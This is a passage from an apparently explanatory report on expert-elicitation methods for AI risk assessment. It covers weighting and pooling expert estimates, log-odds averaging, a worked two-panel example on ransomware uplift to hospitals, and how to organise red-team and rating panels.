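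This test also favours performance weights somewhat, because organisers choose the weights to maximise the same product. The distance between the panel's best guess and the truth is a more neutral measure. Averaging the experts' middle figures gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore cut the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from pooling full distributions, which doesn't require calibration questions.

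Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, questioned whether the method's performance weights encourage honest answers and whether they help on new questions. To test the second point, Clemen left out one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies but not across 40.

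Colson and Cooke replied in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017) that this test is biased against performance weights. When the test leaves out a question that an expert answered badly, the expert's score rises, and so does the expert's weight on that question. Other critics doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. Cooke's response to one such critique, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), pointed to public data on experts' performance that the critics had not used.

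Hemming and colleagues tried weighting the answers of 58 experts from the Great Barrier Reef exercise by how well each expert performed. In a typical group, most versions of the weights narrowed the ranges without making them more or less accurate. They concluded that weighting can help but nobody can count on it in advance. They set and tested the weights on the same 13 questions, which favours weighting.

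Weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Seven of the experts each received all of the weight with some sets and none with others.

An AI developer could write calibration questions from its unpublished test results, such as how many volunteers completed a coding task with an earlier model. The experts' answers would help to weight their estimates of similar quantities, but probably not their estimates of catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about long-range risk, so weighting them by accuracy would hardly have changed the combined estimate of that risk. Equal weights are the safer default for a small AI panel. A few calibration questions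 are still worth including because the answers indicate how far to trust the panel's ranges.

### Mean, median or average log-odds?

Suppose five experts put the probability that an attack would succeed at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The mean is 19.4% and the median is 10%.

A third option is to average the log-odds. The organiser converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which gives −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41. These average −2.00, which converts back to a probability of 11.9%. The table shows how each result would change if one expert had given a more extreme answer.

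| Rule | Original answers | Lowest is 0.02%, not 2% | Highest is 90%, not 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.4% | 19.0% | 25.4% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average log-odds | 11.9% | 5.1% | 16.2% |

The mean is the right choice if the experts hold five rival theories, exactly one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct. The median protects the panel against a typing error or a misread question, but it also discards information about how extreme a well-informed outlier's answer is. Averaging log-odds gives full weight to the difference between one chance in fifty and one in five thousand, which barely changes the mean. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero whatever the other experts said.

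A developer that had promised to delay a release if the probability reached 15% would have to delay under the mean but not under the other two rules. The organiser should therefore choose the rule before seeing any answers.

Ranges need more care because averaging their ends, as IDEA organisers usually do, can produce a range that the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Colson and Cooke report that ranges averaged in this way failed the accuracy test in 18 of 33 studies. Murray and colleagues instead fit a distribution to each expert's answers and draw random samples from all the distributions, which keeps every expert's views in the result.

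Sometimes the organiser shouldn't combine the answers. Hanea and colleagues mention the argument for giving decision-makers several estimates when schools of thought differ sharply. For example, the average of SaferAI's two workshop groups on the hardest puzzle was a figure that nobody in either group believed.

### When to push the result towards 0 or 1

Analysts sometimes move a pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 than any of these rules would put it. This is justified only if the panel's members hold different evidence or the panel has a record of being underconfident.

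If five experts start from even odds that a system is dangerous, and each says 67% (odds of about 2 to 1) after seeing a separate test, their combined evidence favours danger by 2⁵, or 32, to 1. The panel's answer should be 97%, but all three rules give 67%, which would be right only if the experts had all seen the same test.

The adjustment should also start from the experts' initial probability, which may not be 50%. SaferAI's workshop used a starting figure of 25%. If five experts with separate evidence each moved from 25% to 40%, each would have doubled the odds. Combining their evidence would multiply the original odds of 1 to 3 by 32, which gives a probability of about 91%. A formula that pushes results away from 50% would instead lower the pooled 40%, even though all five experts had found evidence that the risk was higher than they had thought.

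After a good discussion, experts have already used each other's evidence, so moving their average probability closer to 0% or 100% would count that evidence again. If the members of a panel assessing an AI system rely mainly on the same developer's report, there is little reason to make this adjustment even to the answers they gave before the discussion.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know how much a new model would help criminals who attack hospitals with ransomware, and can recruit ten experts.

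The organiser looks for different sources of knowledge rather than different job titles. She recruits two people from each of five backgrounds: analysing malware, restoring hospital systems after attacks, investigating criminal groups, insuring companies against attacks, and testing language models. This reduces the risk that everyone overlooks the same thing. The search takes several weeks, and some recruits need help with unfamiliar technical terms. She then tosses a coin to decide which member of each pair joins the first panel and which joins the second.

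In her draft question, she asks how likely it is that criminals could build ransomware with the model. She shows it to two specialists who won't be on either panel, as Hemming and colleagues recommend. One imagines teenagers and the other a professional gang. In the final version, she asks the experts to picture 100 groups of five people who have stolen data before but never written ransomware. Each group has the model for three months, with no outside help. The experts estimate how many of the groups would produce ransomware that gets past a typical hospital's defences.

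This wording stops the experts from answering different questions, but it uses up two specialists who could have served on a panel. It also leaves out groups that hire help, which may be more dangerous.

The experts then have two weeks to submit their estimates and reasons, along with the main facts they relied on and any chatbot they consulted. The organiser gives them the model's test results, which they need to judge the model, but not anyone's earlier estimate of the risk. A website locks every answer, and nobody, including the facilitator, can read any until all are in. This prevents anchoring and cascades, but it causes a delay, and some late experts need reminders. The first panel's best estimates are 2, 5, 10, 20 and 60 groups out of 100.

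Next, the first panel sees all five estimates and the reasons for them, without names, so that a famous name doesn't sway the others. But anonymity also hides who has relevant experience, so the organiser notes the kind of evidence behind each reason, such as "saw this in an investigation". In a small field, these notes may reveal who some of the panellists are.

The facilitator begins the discussion with what the question means. The expert who said 60 turns out to have overlooked the ban on outside help, and lowers the estimate. That expert has also watched beginners use the model to repair broken code, which the developer's report doesn't mention. Hearing this persuades others to raise their estimates. If the experts had only scored separately, neither the mistake nor the observation would have come out. But discussion also lets the experts influence each other, and it depends on a skilled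 facilitator. Hanea and colleagues know of no study that has measured how much facilitators affect such panels.

Everyone then revises their estimate in private, so nobody has to back down in public or pretend to agree, and they give a reason for any change. The revision adds perhaps half an hour. The new estimates are 6, 8, 12, 20 and 25, and the mean has fallen from 19 to 14.

The organiser publishes both rounds under codenames. Readers can see that the experts disagreed widely at first, and that a misread question explains much of the change. If she published only the second round, the panel would look more certain than it was. The drawbacks are that experts may be somewhat embarrassed if colleagues recognise them, and that she has to remove details that could help an attacker.

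Meanwhile, the second panel goes through the same steps with a different facilitator, because a shared one might carry arguments from one panel to the other. Its final estimates are 15, 20, 30, 30 and 35, with a mean of 26. The first panel's range ended at 25, so a developer with only that panel would not have known that equally qualified people could average higher. At least one panel's average must be off by about six points or more. Once both panels have submitted their final answers, the organiser can let each read the other's reasons to find out whether a fact or an assumption explains the gap.

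Splitting ten experts into two panels of five doubles the facilitation work, and five is the smallest panel size that Hanea and colleagues consider reasonably safe from outliers. The overall average won't necessarily be worse than a single panel's, because errors that spread within the separate discussions may partly cancel out.

### Changes for finding failures

Red teamers can begin like a nominal group, by each writing down ways the system might fail. They should hand in their lists instead of reading them aloud in turn, because waiting to speak cut the number of ideas by more than half in Diehl and Stroebe's experiment. They can then search alone, in areas that overlap enough for a capture–recapture estimate of the total number of failures.

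When panel members look for attacks that make a system fail, the organiser has no scores to average and should not hold a vote, because a vote could reject a failure that only one person had the knowledge to find. Someone other than the person who reported the attack should rerun it instead. This takes time, particularly if the system gives different answers to the same input, but it keeps false alarms off the list of failures.

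The second panel becomes a second red team with different instructions. Its most useful result is the number of serious failures it finds that the first team missed. Agreement is a poor goal, because two teams that find the same failures may both have searched only the obvious places.

### Changes for rating outputs

Raters need to talk both before and after rating, because much of their disagreement is about what the scale means. The organiser can have them discuss a dozen practice conversations, then rate the real ones separately and in random order. These ratings are still separate judgments, although the practice session may have taught everyone the same mistaken standard. Comparing two panels that practised separately can reveal this error.

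A panel with hundreds of conversations to rate can't discuss them all. The organiser can have everyone rate the same sample, then choose some conversations from it to discuss because their scores differ, and others at random. If discussion changes the scores of the randomly chosen conversations, the scores nobody discussed probably need correcting too. The organiser should keep all the original ratings, and include a few conversations whose correct rating is beyond dispute to catch raters who have stopped paying attention.

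### What if there isn't enough time or money?

Hemming and colleagues say that an elicitation takes two weeks to four months to prepare and another two to six weeks to run. They suggest asking at most 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. At that rate, the 50 sets of estimates for one of SaferAI's ransomware scenarios would take each expert about three days. Some developers release new models every few months, so by the time a full elicitation ends, the model it assessed may no longer be the latest.

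Locking answers before a meeting and publishing both rounds cost almost nothing, so both are worth doing even on a tight budget. Discussion and a second panel are expensive, so the organiser can keep them for the few estimates that matter most. She can find these by raising and lowering each number in the risk model in turn to see which ones change the total most. A standing panel would save time on recruitment and training, although its members would come to know each other's views.

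### What if experts can't share their evidence?

Some experts hold classified information or have signed agreements that forbid them to describe a system's weaknesses. These experts can give a number but not their reasons, which makes herding more likely because the rest of the panel can only defer to them or ignore them.

A facilitator with permission to read everything could pass on as much as the rules allow and mark where something is missing. The organiser could also run two panels, one made up of people with access to the secret evidence and the other working only from public evidence. If the panels' answers are close, the secret evidence probably matters little. A large difference could come from the evidence or from differences between the panels' members, since the organiser couldn't assign them at random.

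### What if there are hardly any experts?

SaferAI invited 43 specialists and recruited only nine. If only four people in the world understand a subject and they are split into two panels of two, one mistaken estimate could badly skew a panel's average. It would be better to keep the four together, record their separate answers before any discussion, and recruit the second panel from neighbouring fields.

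Hemming and colleagues give some support for including a wider range of people on the panel. They say that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are very poor guides to who will make good estimates, and that an expert mainly needs to be able to understand the questions. Hospital security staff may know less about malware than the four specialists, but they are less likely to share the specialists' assumptions. If the specialists say 5% and the hospital staff say 30%, the organiser should find out whether the hospital staff misunderstood the malware or the specialists misunderstood hospitals before averaging the two figures.

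### Who gives the final answer?

A company has to decide whether to release a model, and its managers may complain that ten estimates from two panels don't tell them what to do. One response is to use SHELF, another established procedure, in which experts discuss their private estimates and then agree on a single distribution. In a recent study with three experts, the distribution they agreed on was better than any of their individual ones. But a study of three people is very weak evidence, and because SHELF doesn't include a second private round, nobody can tell who changed their mind and who merely gave in.

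The managers can also get a single answer without asking the experts for one. Before the panels start, a named executive can commit to a rule, such as delaying the release if either panel's mean reaches 20%. In the ransomware example, the second panel's 26% would trigger a delay despite the first panel's 14%. The experts are responsible for their estimates, and the executive for the threshold, which depends on how much risk the company is willing to impose on other people. Koessler and Schuett urge AI companies to set up structures that ensure risk assessments actually affect decisions. A rule like this ensures that only if the executive has to explain any departure from it in writing.
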